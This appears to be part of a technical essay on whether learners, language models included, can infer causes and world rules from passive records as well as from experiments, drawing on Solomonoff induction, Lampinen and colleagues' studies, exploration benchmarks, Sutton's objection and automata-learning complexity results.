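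Observed orbits could also fit more than one mechanism. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier attributed irregularities in Uranus's motion to an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune within a degree of his predicted position. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain a similar irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but that planet does not exist. Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with general relativity, which corrected an error in Newton's law of gravity.

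### Simplicity and the falling apple

The most ambitious argument for passive learning relies on a preference for simple explanations. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that, like AIXI, applies Bayes' rule to every computable world. If the shortest program for a world has $K$ bits, the predictor gives that world a starting weight of at least $2^{-K}$.

Suppose the true world gives the outputs $y$ the probability $\mu(y)$, given the actions taken. The ideal predictor's probability $M(y)$ includes the true world's share, so $M(y) \geq 2^{-K}\mu(y)$. Taking logarithms gives

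$$-\log_2 M(y) \;\leq\; -\log_2 \mu(y) + K.$$

The predictor's total log loss therefore exceeds that of someone who knew the true rules by at most $K$ bits, however long the record. If the rules take 1,000 bits to write down, the predictor's expected loss can exceed that person's by 0.01 bits or more on at most 100,000 presses, even if the number of presses is unlimited.

This is a strong guarantee for prediction, but it covers only the outputs that follow the actions taken. A record containing only Resets cannot distinguish the original machine from the double-reset machine, so their relative weights never change. The starting weights probably favour the double-reset machine even if the original is the true one, because a lamp that lights at random with even odds, whichever button someone presses, has a shorter description than a rule with a hidden bit. Description lengths also depend on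 the programming language. Any two standard languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but when the lengths are close, that difference can change which machine gets more weight. Finally, no computer can run the ideal predictor exactly.

A practical system can work from very little data if its designers build in strong assumptions. *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a program called the Apperception Engine, which looks for causal rules, and if necessary unseen objects, that would produce a given sequence. The program requires that the objects form one connected space, that constraints link the concepts, that these constraints hold at every moment, and that causal rules connect successive states. Each sequence contained less than 300 bits. The program predicted missing and future readings much better than neural networks did, and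 it matched human performance on sequence puzzles from intelligence tests. Its accuracy fell noticeably when Evans and colleagues removed any one of the four requirements. The puzzles suited such assumptions, and the program did not deal with actions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a much bolder claim in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). Stars begin to flicker, one per second, and spell out a message of 4,194,304 bits. Humanity, which in the story has an average IQ of 140, studies it for ten years before a second message arrives. By then two theories of the first message remain. The second message rules out one of them, leaving the theory that the first was a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and people gradually work out the physics of the senders' world. In the story's most disputed passage, Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering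 general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it was "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis".

In a reply titled *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the physicist who writes as titotal (2023) grants that a few frames could reveal three-dimensional objects and perhaps acceleration, but argues that they contain almost no evidence about gravity. Two apples that fall side by side do not visibly move towards each other. If they weigh 0.1 kg each and are half a metre apart, the force between them is about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons, which would move each by about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is ten times smaller, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. The visible motion also fits many other explanations, such as a room inside an accelerating spaceship or a floor that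 attracts everything equally. titotal illustrates the post with computer-generated pictures of an apple and some grass, made by programs that contain neither Newton's nor Einstein's law of gravity.

Simple arithmetic supports this reply. Two frames give the apple's speed and three give its acceleration, but checking whether the acceleration is constant takes at least four. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for such a fall differ by roughly one part in a billion, which is far less than one pixel, so the frames provide almost no evidence for one theory over the other.

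Whether Yudkowsky's claim is true depends on what "under direct consideration" means. Solomonoff's predictor gives general relativity some weight before it sees any frames, so on a weak reading the claim is true, but what the apple shows has little to do with it. On titotal's stronger reading, the claim means that the predictor learns from the frames that gravity is probably a force between masses, which is almost certainly false. *That Alien Message* concedes that data carry no information about a quantity they are uncorrelated with.

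titotal goes too far, however, in concluding that no intelligence could find the laws of physics without actual experiments. The two tests of general relativity that the post describes, Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun, were both observations. Nor would experiments inside the room help much, since Einstein's theory starts from the principle that in a small enough room nobody can tell gravity from acceleration. What the webcam lacks is a view of the sky and enough precision. The wider point of the story, that a better reasoner could get far more from the same data than people do, survives the reply. But in the story too, people learn much of the aliens' science by reading their physics papers, which report experiments.

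### Video without action labels

Some systems learn to infer unrecorded actions from video. *Genie* (2024) describes a model with 11 billion parameters that learned from unlabelled internet videos and can turn a picture into a simple playable world. The player chooses among a few "latent actions", which are codes the model learned during training.

*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) explains how this kind of learning works. One network looks at two successive frames and produces a code. A second network tries to reconstruct the second frame from only the first frame and the code. Training therefore rewards a code that contains whatever information about the second frame is missing from the first, which the designers hope is the action. Another network can then learn which code usually comes next, and the designers use a small set of videos with recorded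 actions to map codes to real commands.

The code may not mean what its designers want. If it can hold enough information, it can simply be a copy of the next frame. If the people in the video always do the same thing in the same situation, the second network can predict the next frame without the code, which may then be empty. The meaning of a code might also vary, so that code 1 means "left" in one room and "right" in another. Lachapelle proves that a version of the method avoids these faults under certain conditions. The present frame and the action must fully determine the next frame, and different actions must always have different effects. Each action's effect must vary continuously with the situation, and the situations in which people take that action must form one connected region. For any two actions, there must also be some situations in which people sometimes take one and sometimes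 the other, which is a form of coverage.

Chance creates a harder problem. Imagine a video of the two-button machine in which only the lamp is visible. The code that best reconstructs the next frame records whether the lamp will be lit. Someone using the resulting model could switch the lamp on and off at will, which nobody can do with the real machine. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) describes a similar fault with videos from head-mounted cameras, where the codes tend to represent camera movement instead of physical changes in the scene. Its remedies include image features that are less sensitive to such noise, a less noisy training target, and a requirement that a code keep its meaning when researchers swap it between scenes with different backgrounds.

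Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, uses differences between people as a natural experiment. If a video shows a television changing channel, the set may be faulty or somebody may be using a remote control, and one viewer's record isn't enough to tell which. But suppose the channel changes in 10% of the minutes when one person is watching and in 60% when another is. If the set is the same and viewers can affect it only through the remote, the difference must come from how they use the remote. Schur proves that if the demonstrators vary enough, the actions and their effects can be identified from the data, except for the actions' names, and that a small amount of labelled data is enough to supply the names.

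"Sufficiently varied" is a demanding condition. Schur's method selects the least extreme effects that explain the data. For these two viewers, it would estimate that one action changes the channel 10% of the time and the other 60%, and that each viewer always takes the same action. This is wrong if the remote always works and the viewers just use it at different rates. With two possible actions, the method is right only if one demonstrator always takes the first and another always takes the second. The condition is weaker when there are more actions, but the demonstrators' habits still have to differ widely.

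Systems meant to control something therefore combine unlabelled video with a smaller amount of data that includes actions. *GeoLAM* (2026) learns its codes entirely from videos of people, then connects those codes to a robot using demonstrations with recorded robot actions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned the effects of mouse and keyboard inputs in the game Minecraft from a small share of videos labelled with actions, and most of its other knowledge from unlabelled ones. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game, though its model had a short memory and was imprecise about what the player was carrying. Zhu likewise treats passive video and action records as complementary. A learner can find out from video how things move and what tends to happen, but it needs something else to connect a change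 on the screen with a command it can give.

### What takes the place of an experiment

An experimenter who picks each action by coin flip ensures that the action is not adjusted to the hidden state. A passive observer has to assume something similar, that separate parts of the world are not adjusted to one another. The alternatives the observer wants to reject all require such an adjustment. The device that sets $Y$ first needs noise that vanishes at exactly the right values. The circuit in which B controls A needs two changes on the same day that together leave B's relation to A unchanged. To match the informed operator's record, the blind operator has to press Hold after a lit Reset with probability 0.9, which is exactly the lamp's reliability. An observer who finds these coincidences implausible can reject the alternatives without an experiment.

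The assumption is reasonable for planets, but much less so where somebody acts with a purpose, because people adjust one thing to another. The blind operator's 0.9 would be no coincidence if she had learned how reliable the lamp was. With a good thermostat, the heating burns more fuel on cold days and the room stays at 20 degrees, so fuel use and room temperature are uncorrelated, and an observer might conclude that the heating does nothing. Recording the weather doesn't help if the thermostat is perfect, because the heating always burns the same amount of fuel in the same weather. Turning off the heating for an hour would show whether it warms the room.

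## Learning from recorded experiments how to run new ones

A learner that only has records can't run experiments during training, but the records may describe experiments that people ran. From enough of these descriptions, it might learn a general procedure of changing one thing, watching what follows, and acting on the result. It could then use that procedure to experiment in a new situation.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) propose and test this intermediate position in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They ask whether an agent could become a scientist by reading a textbook about earlier experiments. They accept that an agent generally has to intervene in a new system to find the causes at work there, so it must be able to act after training. But they claim that it doesn't need to have acted during training.

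Suppose a factory makes machines with two unlabeled buttons, Hold and Reset. The left button is Hold on half of the machines and Reset on the other half. A learner cannot work out from records of other machines which kind a new one is, but those records may include how technicians find out. They press the left button ten times and treat it as Hold if at least eight of the ten readings are alike. That happens 93% of the time if the button is Hold and 11% of the time if it is Reset. A learner that predicts the technicians' presses well has to reproduce this rule. If somebody then connects it to a new machine and lets it carry out the presses it predicts, it will identify the buttons correctly about nine times in ten.

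This learner also avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. The imitator of the informed operator went wrong because the operator knew the bit and the imitator did not. The technicians start out knowing no more than their imitator, so their choice to press the left button is no evidence about the machine.

### Experiment first, then pursue the goal

The formal argument concerns a world of $n$ variables whose causal diagram has no loops. Each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise, passed through a fixed function, and the agent can set any variable to a chosen value. In every demonstration, an expert begins with the experiments

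$$do(X_1 = x_1), \; do(X_2 = x_2), \; \dots, \; do(X_n = x_n)$$

and then takes whatever actions best achieve a goal, given the results. The first part is the same in every world, so a learner that imitates it well will also carry it out in a new one. It will then have the information that the expert would have had. What remains is a rule that leads from experimental results to a good action, and every demonstration is an example of that rule. The causal hierarchy theorem is no obstacle, because the learner is no longer working from observations alone.

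The argument assumes that the experiments are enough to identify the diagram. For example, if two causes had an effect only in combination, the expert would have to set both at once. The argument also doesn't show whether a real network would apply the rule correctly to results unlike any in its training data.

### Five variables and a missing link

Lampinen and colleagues built a world with five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal diagram, new arrow strengths and new noise levels. The agent had five steps to explore. At each step it could set one variable to 4 or −4, and it saw all five values before and after. It was then told which variable to maximise, and its reward depended on that variable's value after its next actions. A transformer learned only to predict the actions of an expert program, which set each variable once, inferred the diagram and chose the best action.

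D did not affect E, even indirectly, in any of the 1,277 possible training diagrams, though a common cause could make the two correlated. In the tests, the agent had to maximise E, and the strongest influence on E ran through D. The network had separate inputs and actions for each variable, so its design did not build in the fact that an arrow from D to E works like an arrow from A to B.

The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. A cruder method might have earned much of that reward, so Lampinen and colleagues also compared the agent's choices with those of four simple rules. One repeated the action that had preceded the target's highest value. Another repeated the action that had changed the target most, reversing its sign if the target had fallen. The other two chose the variable with the strongest statistical relation to the target, one without controlling for the other variables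 and one after controlling for them. The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched those of any rule.

Two further experiments show that this success depended on the agent's ability to intervene while exploring and on the variety of its training diagrams. In the first, the agent could only watch the variables during the exploration phase, in both training and testing. It earned much less, and less still with no exploration phase. The second experiment reduced the variety of the training diagrams. With 428 possible diagrams, the agent coped less well with the new link, and with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of having memorised its training data. The factory example suggests why variety matters. If every machine in the record had Hold on the left, a learner could predict the technicians perfectly while ignoring the ten readings, and it would then misuse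 every machine of the other kind.

The agents could also adapt their experiments to some extent. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in that episode, and the expert tested only those. The agents learned to do the same for combinations of variables they had never seen an expert test. When Lampinen and colleagues trained agents on worlds with purely linear effects and tested them on nonlinear ones, the agents still earned over 75% of the best possible reward.

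These worlds are far tidier than real ones. The diagrams are small, the supply of demonstrations is unlimited, and the expert always experiments before doing anything else. Lampinen and colleagues claim only that passive learning can be enough, not that it is as efficient as active learning.

### Explanations and a language model

People often record why something happened as well as what happened. To test what these explanations add, Lampinen and colleagues used a game in which an agent sees objects that differ in colour, shape and texture, and earns a reward for choosing the odd one out. In one version, the rewarded object in every training record was unique in all three properties. The records therefore fit three rules equally well, and no amount of such data could distinguish between them.

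The researchers trained agents to imitate an expert in this game and also to predict written explanations of the outcomes. They then tested the agents on objects that were each unique in only one respect. Agents that had predicted explanations about shape tended to choose the object with the unique shape, and those that had predicted explanations about colour or texture tended to choose by that feature instead. The explanations gave the agents information that was missing from their observations. But because the agents followed whichever explanations they were given, false ones would presumably have influenced them just as much.

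In a harder version, the rewarded feature changed from game to game, and the agent could use a magic wand to find it. It could give one object a new colour, for instance, then choose the object that this made unique and see whether it earned a reward. Lampinen and colleagues described this version in words to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. Its prompt contained four complete games as examples. The researchers left each of the three features out of the examples in turn and tested the model on that feature, so if the rewarded feature in the examples was always colour or shape, in the test it was texture. The model had to choose its own experiments, then pick one of three objects in a final round.

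Chinchilla found and used the missing feature much more often than chance, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It also did well when the final round contained an unexpected fourth object.

Chinchilla had a good deal of help. The researchers chose each prompt as the best of ten on practice games, and the expert in the examples always tested colour, then shape, then texture. When they changed the expert to stop testing once it had found the answer, Chinchilla did drastically worse with texture left out, a case in which no example showed the expert testing texture. Chinchilla could apply a demonstrated procedure to a new case, which is a lesser ability than devising a procedure itself.

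### Knowing facts and finding things out

A language model can know a lot about causes without being able to discover any. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) explains that scientific text contains causal claims, and that the patterns in those claims follow real causes because the writers understood them. A model that learns these patterns can often tell which of two things causes the other. The paper cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 did this with accuracy well above chance. This knowledge doesn't cover new systems that nobody has written about.

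*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) introduces 70 text games in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. In one game, for example, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many of the games have a separate mode for experimenting. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70. When the researchers gave it a short description of each game's rules and goal, but no advice on strategy, it won 69 and almost stopped using the experimental mode. So it could nearly always use the rules once it had them, and its difficulty was in discovering them.

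That difficulty is shrinking. The strongest model in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, won 50 games without the rules. At least one person won each game on their first attempt, but the study doesn't report how often people failed, so we can't compare the models with a typical person.

Even people learn less from watching an experiment than from choosing it. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave 306 adults a machine and four objects, some of which could switch it on. Under one rule, any one of these active objects was enough. Under a harder rule, all of them had to be present. A third of the participants chose their own tests. Another third each watched the tests and results of one of these people, and so had the same evidence. Under the harder rule, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those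 who watched.

The final third proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% of them succeeded. They may simply have been confused by results for tests they hadn't proposed. Comparing the other two groups is more informative. An ideal reasoner would learn as much from watching as from choosing, since both groups saw the same evidence and the people choosing had no inside knowledge. People apparently learn less from watching, perhaps because the tests they choose address whatever they are unsure about at that moment.

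Samiei and colleagues also let six language models choose tests. Under the harder rule, GPT-5 got both the objects and the rule right in 22 of 24 trials, compared with 34 of the 51 people who chose their own tests. The weakest model succeeded once. In their successful trials, people used about 11 tests on average and GPT-5 used about 10. There are 32 possible answers and each test has two possible results, so an ideal experimenter would need about five tests. Samiei and colleagues conclude that models still lag behind the best human explorers, but they chose those explorers from among the people who got everything right.

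### Exploring without instructions

The tests so far mainly measure whether a learner finds the rules or wins the game. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether exploration produces a world model. In its benchmark, AutumnBench, a player first explores one of 43 small grid worlds for as long as it likes, without reward. It then has to fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when one of the world's rules changes, or reach a target arrangement. The player can't prepare for these tasks by learning one good sequence of actions, because it gets the details only after it finishes exploring.

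People did better than all five models in every world. The models rarely used the button that returns a world to its starting state, and Claude 4 Sonnet never pressed it in 31 of the 43 worlds. People pressed it at least once in every world, and afterwards they often repeated many of their earlier actions. This is sensible because repeating a sequence with one change shows what the change does. The models also tended to keep their original rules when later observations contradicted them.

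Warrier and colleagues set a demanding human standard, the 80th percentile of 20 human attempts at each problem, while each model had one attempt. The models date from 2025, and later ones have improved quickly on a similar benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of games without instructions. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the player sees coloured grids of 64 by 64 cells and a list of available actions, but has to discover what the objects are, what the actions do and what completes a level. The score counts only completed levels and gives less credit to players who use more actions than people did.

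When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%. Battleday and colleagues report that by August, Claude Opus 5, running inside a product called Prime Agent, had reached 95.5% on the benchmark's public games. Developers can practise on the public games, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

Some of the original difficulty may have been reading the grids. When Battleday and colleagues translated five of the games into short lines of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro won all five in about as many steps as people took.

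The rise in scores is evidence that current systems can discover unfamiliar rules by acting. It is much weaker evidence about what they learned from records, because developers also train such systems by letting them act. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, note that models increasingly learn to write code by running it and seeing what happens. A model that explores well may have learned to do so from text, from such practice, or from both. Chinchilla provides clearer evidence about learning from records because it was trained only to predict text, but its game was much easier.

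### Sutton's objection

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who co-invented predictive state representations, are prominent reinforcement learning researchers who think records of human knowledge are the wrong foundation. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested that a system needs a world model to imitate so much human text. Sutton replied that people have a model of the world, but imitating them is different from having one. He argued that language models can predict what a person would say but "don't have the ability to predict what will happen."

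Sutton's reason is that the next word is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. A learner that predicts the result of an action can check the prediction against what happens. In his view, a language model in conversation has no such check. Nothing defines the right thing to say, and an unexpected reply will not change the model.

Silver and Sutton add a historical argument. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on human thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. Moving from each way of thinking to the next required people to form hypotheses, run experiments and correct their principles. Silver and Sutton conclude that an agent that doesn't test its ideas against reality in this way will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge", however sophisticated it is.

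The distinction between what people say and what happens is less sharp than Sutton makes it. Suppose a technician's notebook reads "pressed Hold, lamp dark". The technician wrote "dark" because the lamp was dark. A model that gave that word a probability of 0.1 incurs a loss of 3.3 bits, and training adjusts the model toward what the machine did, as the technician recorded it. Lampinen and colleagues likewise observe that the data in a scientific paper don't become observational just because somebody reads the paper instead of writing it.

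Corrections of this kind are limited because writers make mistakes and leave things out, and because they test their own ideas rather than the learner's. If the learner has a false belief that no writer tested, nothing in the text will correct it. Sutton is right about those cases, which include most of what a scientist would want to discover.

Patel also objected that models do respond to surprises, since they often notice partway through a problem that an approach has failed and try another. Sutton, though, is talking about lasting changes to what the network has learned. Lampinen's agents found the link from D to E without such changes, working it out after training from the results of their own experiments. But they would lose what they found once it dropped out of their memory. Sutton thinks this matters because the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance.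 A new employee, for example, has to learn what particular clients like and remember it the next day.

Patel also suggested that imitation could provide a starting point for learning from experience. Silver and Sutton's own example of AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, seems to support him. It began with about a hundred thousand human-written proofs, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a system that checks them. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge isn't necessarily bad in principle, but has always turned out badly in practice because researchers become attached to it. He pointed to AlphaZero, which improved on an earlier Go program by dropping human knowledge and learning from play alone.

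### An experiment to separate the two views

Both sides agree that a learner has to interact with a new world to discover how it works. They disagree about whether the ability to learn from that interaction can come from records. Testing this would require several copies of one network with different training:

| Network | Training |
|---|---|
| Conclusions only | Predicts text that states what experiments found but never how anyone ran them |
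| Full accounts | Predicts the same text with the procedures, results and mistakes included |
| Practice | Predicts the full accounts, then also acts in many worlds and learns from the results |

The text would have to exclude transcripts of AI systems that had learned by acting. After training, the researchers would fix the networks' weights and let each network explore new worlds whose rules contradict the text's descriptions of similar worlds. They would then ask each network about interventions it hadn't tried, and count the actions it had needed to answer correctly.

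If records can teach experimentation, the network with full accounts should do much better than the one with conclusions only, and nearly as well as the one with practice. If Sutton is right, the first two should do about equally badly. Some of the worlds should also require a kind of experiment that the text never describes. For example, one might add a factory machine whose left button keeps the bit for two presses and resets it by a coin toss on every third. A learner that had only copied the technicians would press the button ten times, count the readings and call it either Hold or Reset. One that had learned what the ten presses were for might notice that neither answer fits and try a different test.

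## How much more data and computation passive learning needs

A learner that has only records can often find the same structure as one that can experiment, if the records are varied enough and it knows something about how people made them. But it may need far more data or computing time. Mathematicians have worked out how much more for a few simple kinds of world. Psychologists and computer scientists have also measured the difference by giving two learners the same data and letting only one of them choose it.

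### Sealed machines

In a 1956 paper on thought experiments, the mathematician Edward Moore imagined an experimenter who can press a machine's buttons and watch its output but can't see its internal state. The machine has a finite number of states. Moore proved that if two states of an $n$-state machine differ in their behaviour at all, some sequence of at most $n-1$ presses will show the difference. But each press also changes the state. In some machines, a suitable experiment can distinguish any given pair of starting states, but no single experiment can identify the starting state among all of them. Moore also proved that for any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same results, so the experimenter needs to know a limit on the number of states to identify the machine.

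A passive observer has only a log of what people pressed and what the machine did, and might look for the smallest machine that fits it. With two buttons, one lamp and ten states, there are about $10^{23}$ possible machines. E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin proved in 1978 that finding a machine with at most $n$ states that fits a given log is NP-complete. An efficient method that always worked would therefore also solve thousands of other problems, such as scheduling. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists think none exists. Rivest and Schapire, in *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* (1994), add that if none exists, Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth's work also rules out efficient approximate solutions.

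These results apply to a learner that has to write down a small machine. A neural network only has to predict what the machine will do, and might represent it in some other way. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that even then, no feasible learner can learn to predict every finite machine of moderate size from random examples, if certain codes are secure. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Anyone can therefore make as many pairs of encrypted and original messages as they like, and a learner that could generalise from these pairs could read new messages without the key. A finite machine of moderate size can do the decrypting, provided its input repeats the encrypted message and some calculations from it many times, so a learner that could predict every such machine could break the code.

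Rivest and Schapire conclude that active experimentation is "an indispensable tool" for inferring finite machines. This is true if the learner must be guaranteed to succeed on every machine, but most machines do not contain a secret key. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (Ron and Rubinfeld, 1997) cites an earlier result that, when a machine's states have randomly chosen outputs, a passive learner can typically learn to predict it from a record of random presses. The transformers that learned 19 automata from random sequences also had less trouble than the worst case would suggest.

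### A learner that asks questions

In 1987 Angluin published L*, an algorithm that avoids the worst case by using two kinds of query. The first returns what the machine shows after any chosen sequence of presses from the starting state. The second submits a complete machine to a teacher, who either confirms it or supplies a sequence on which it fails.

A simple example is a machine with a reliable lamp and a hidden counter that starts at 0. The Step button moves the counter from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 back to 0. Reset returns it to 0, and the lamp is lit only at 2. The learner knows about the buttons and the lamp but not the counter. It keeps a table with a row for each sequence of presses it has considered and a column for each test applied afterwards. University of Oxford's *DFA learning* describes a version in which the rows that stand for states must all differ. Pressing any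 button after the sequence for one of these rows must lead to a row that matches one of them.

At first the only test is to look at the lamp. It is dark at the start, after one Step and after one Reset, so the learner proposes a machine with one state and a lamp that is always dark. The teacher replies that two Steps light the lamp. The proposal had treated the situation after one Step as the same as the start, but one more Step lights the lamp only in the first case. The learner therefore adds a test, which is to press Step and look, and gives the situation after one Step a state of its own. The situation after two Steps now matches neither state, so it becomes a third:

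| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more Step | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | dark | dark | first |
| Step | dark | lit | second |
| Step, Step | lit | dark | third |
| Reset | dark | dark | first |
| Step, Reset | dark | dark | first |
| Step, Step, Step | dark | dark | first |
| Step, Step, Reset | dark | dark | first |

Every press now leads to a state already in the table. The learner proposes the three-state machine that the table describes, and the teacher confirms it. Filling the whole table took eleven different sequences of presses.

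Each row lists some of the predictions that define a predictive state, so different rows must belong to different predictive states. The table can't have more distinct rows than the machine has states, and each counterexample adds at least one distinct row. With $n$ states and $k$ buttons, the final table has at most $nk + 1$ rows and $n$ columns. Learning a machine with 100 states and two buttons takes at most about 20,000 sequences, plus a few to analyse each counterexample.

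A passive learner could fill in the same table from a record that happened to contain the right sequences. The task gets hard when the record has gaps and the learner has to guess which incomplete rows belong together. Good examples can also replace questions. Ibarra and Jiang show in *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* that a learner that asks nothing about individual sequences can still succeed in polynomial time if the teacher always gives the lexicographically first counterexample. Giving the shortest one isn't enough.

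L* also has to return the machine to its starting state before each sequence. Rivest and Schapire developed a method that avoids these resets by grouping tests, whereas L* groups histories. Two tests are equivalent if they give the same result from every state. Suppose a machine holds a row of $n$ bits and shows only the leftmost one, and the learner can flip that bit or rotate the row. The machine has $2^n$ states but only $2n$ classes of test, two for each bit (its value and the opposite value). A learner can predict every output by tracking the current result of each class. Rivest and Schapire's program used this idea to learn a machine based on Rubik's Cube, with about $10^{19}$ states, in about two minutes on a DEC MicroVAX, after visiting only a tiny fraction of the states.

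### The combination lock

Real experimenters have no teacher to tell them whether a proposed machine is right, but they can test it on random sequences. If it passes 300 of these tests, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such sequences, though any sequences it does fail on may be important ones.

Suppose a lock has two buttons and a lamp that lights only after the right sequence of 20 presses. There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible combinations. Nothing shows whether the first few presses were right, so each failed attempt rules out only one combination. An experimenter who restarts the lock before each attempt needs about half a million attempts on average. Ron and Rubinfeld explain that, because of such locks, exact learning by experiment takes exponential time in the worst case, even when the learner can restart the machine. L* seems to avoid this only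 because its teacher has to reveal the combination when the learner proposes that the lamp is always dark.

A passive observer can learn the combination from one run if the record shows somebody who knows it opening the lock. The operator of the two-button machine misled observers because she knew something they didn't, but here the actor's extra knowledge saves the observer half a million attempts.

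The lock is hard to learn because random presses almost never reach its last state. Ron and Rubinfeld measure this difficulty by a machine's cover time, the number of random presses that gives a learner at least an even chance of visiting every state, wherever it starts. They prove that an experimenter who knows an upper limit on the cover time can learn the exact machine in time polynomial in that limit, with no teacher and no restarts. This holds even if each output has a fixed chance, below one half, of being wrong.

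### Counting experiments on causal diagrams

Identifying a causal diagram can take surprisingly few experiments. If each of eight variables directly affects all those after it in some order, perfect observational data leave all $8! = 40{,}320$ orders possible. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) calculate how many experiments would identify the diagram in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*. They assume no hidden common causes, no causal loops, no bias in which cases the researcher sees, and enough data in each experiment to know exactly which variables are independent.

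Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one of two variables, X and Y, directly affects the other. If she randomises only X and the two remain related whatever other variables she holds fixed, X directly affects Y. If they don't, either Y affects X or they have no direct connection, because randomising X removes the effects of its usual causes. If she randomises neither, she learns whether they are directly connected but possibly not in which direction. If she randomises both, she learns nothing about the pair. She can therefore find out whether they are directly connected, and in which direction, by randomising only X in one experiment and either only Y or neither in another.

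One experiment can test many pairs at once. Number the variables A to H from 0 to 7 in binary, so that A is 000, B is 001 and H is 111. In each of the first three experiments, randomise the variables that have a 1 in a particular position:

| Experiment | Variables randomised |
|---|---|
| 1 | E, F, G, H |
| 2 | C, D, G, H |
| 3 | B, D, F, H |
| 4 | none |

Any two variables have different numbers, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and not the other. The first three experiments all randomise H, which hides anything that affects it. The fourth experiment is ordinary observation, which leaves H unrandomised so that those effects can show up. If there were only the other seven variables, the first three experiments would be enough.

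Eberhardt and colleagues prove that $\log_2 N + 1$ experiments, rounded down, are enough for $N$ variables if any number of them can be randomised at once, and that the worst case requires that many. A researcher who can randomise only one variable at a time needs $N - 1$. For eight variables the numbers are 4 and 7, and for a thousand they are 10 and 999. With 64 variables and at most eight randomised at once, the paper's scheme takes 19 experiments, compared with 7 if there is no limit and 63 if only one can be randomised at a time.

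These figures count experiments rather than trials, and a single experiment on a thousand variables might need an enormous number of trials. They still show that experimenters don't have to test every possible cause separately. Observation reveals which pairs are connected, so the experiments only have to find the directions of those connections.

### Data collected under a fixed plan

In many practical problems, a learner has to find a good way of acting from runs that somebody else collected. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies how many runs the learner needs if the collector chooses a policy in advance, knowing nothing about the world, and never adapts it. The learner sees the full state at every step.

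Let the world have $S$ states and $A$ actions, and let each run last $H$ steps. A method is sound if, with probability greater than $1 - \delta$, it returns a policy whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/2 and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, a sound method needs at least

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

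runs, where $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". The bound holds even if the collector uses the best possible fixed policy, and even if every action has a certain effect. If the number of states and the length of the runs grow together, the required data grow exponentially.

The proof uses another combination lock, but this one shows which stage it has reached. Suppose again that it has two buttons and 20 stages. A correct press leads to the next stage and a wrong one to a dead end. Opening the lock gives a reward that varies randomly around an average of either 0.5 or −0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, and everything else gives zero. The learner has to decide whether the lock is worth opening. This world has 21 states, including the dead end, so the exponent is 20.

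The best fixed policy is to press each button half the time, which opens the lock once in $2^{20}$ runs. Only those runs help to distinguish the two possible averages. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, each provides $8\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$ units of information on average, measured in natural logarithms. After $m$ runs, the learner must have a chance of at least

$$\frac14 \exp\!\left(-\frac{0.5\,m}{2^{20}}\right)$$

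of choosing wrongly in one of the two worlds. To bring this below 0.05, the collector has to record about 3.4 million runs.

An experimenter can change her presses as she learns. If a press leads to a dead end, the other button must be the right one at that stage, so she finds the combination after at most 20 failures. She can then open the lock 11 times to learn with about 95% confidence whether the average reward is positive, which brings the total to at most 31 runs. She had no such advantage with the earlier lock because it didn't show whether she was making progress.

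Other fixed policies are worse. If the collector presses a favourite button 90% of the time, a lock that requires the other button at every stage opens once in $10^{20}$ runs. Starting with a nearly optimal policy doesn't help in general either. In the example, a policy that never opens the lock is at most 0.5 below the best one, but its records contain no information about the reward.

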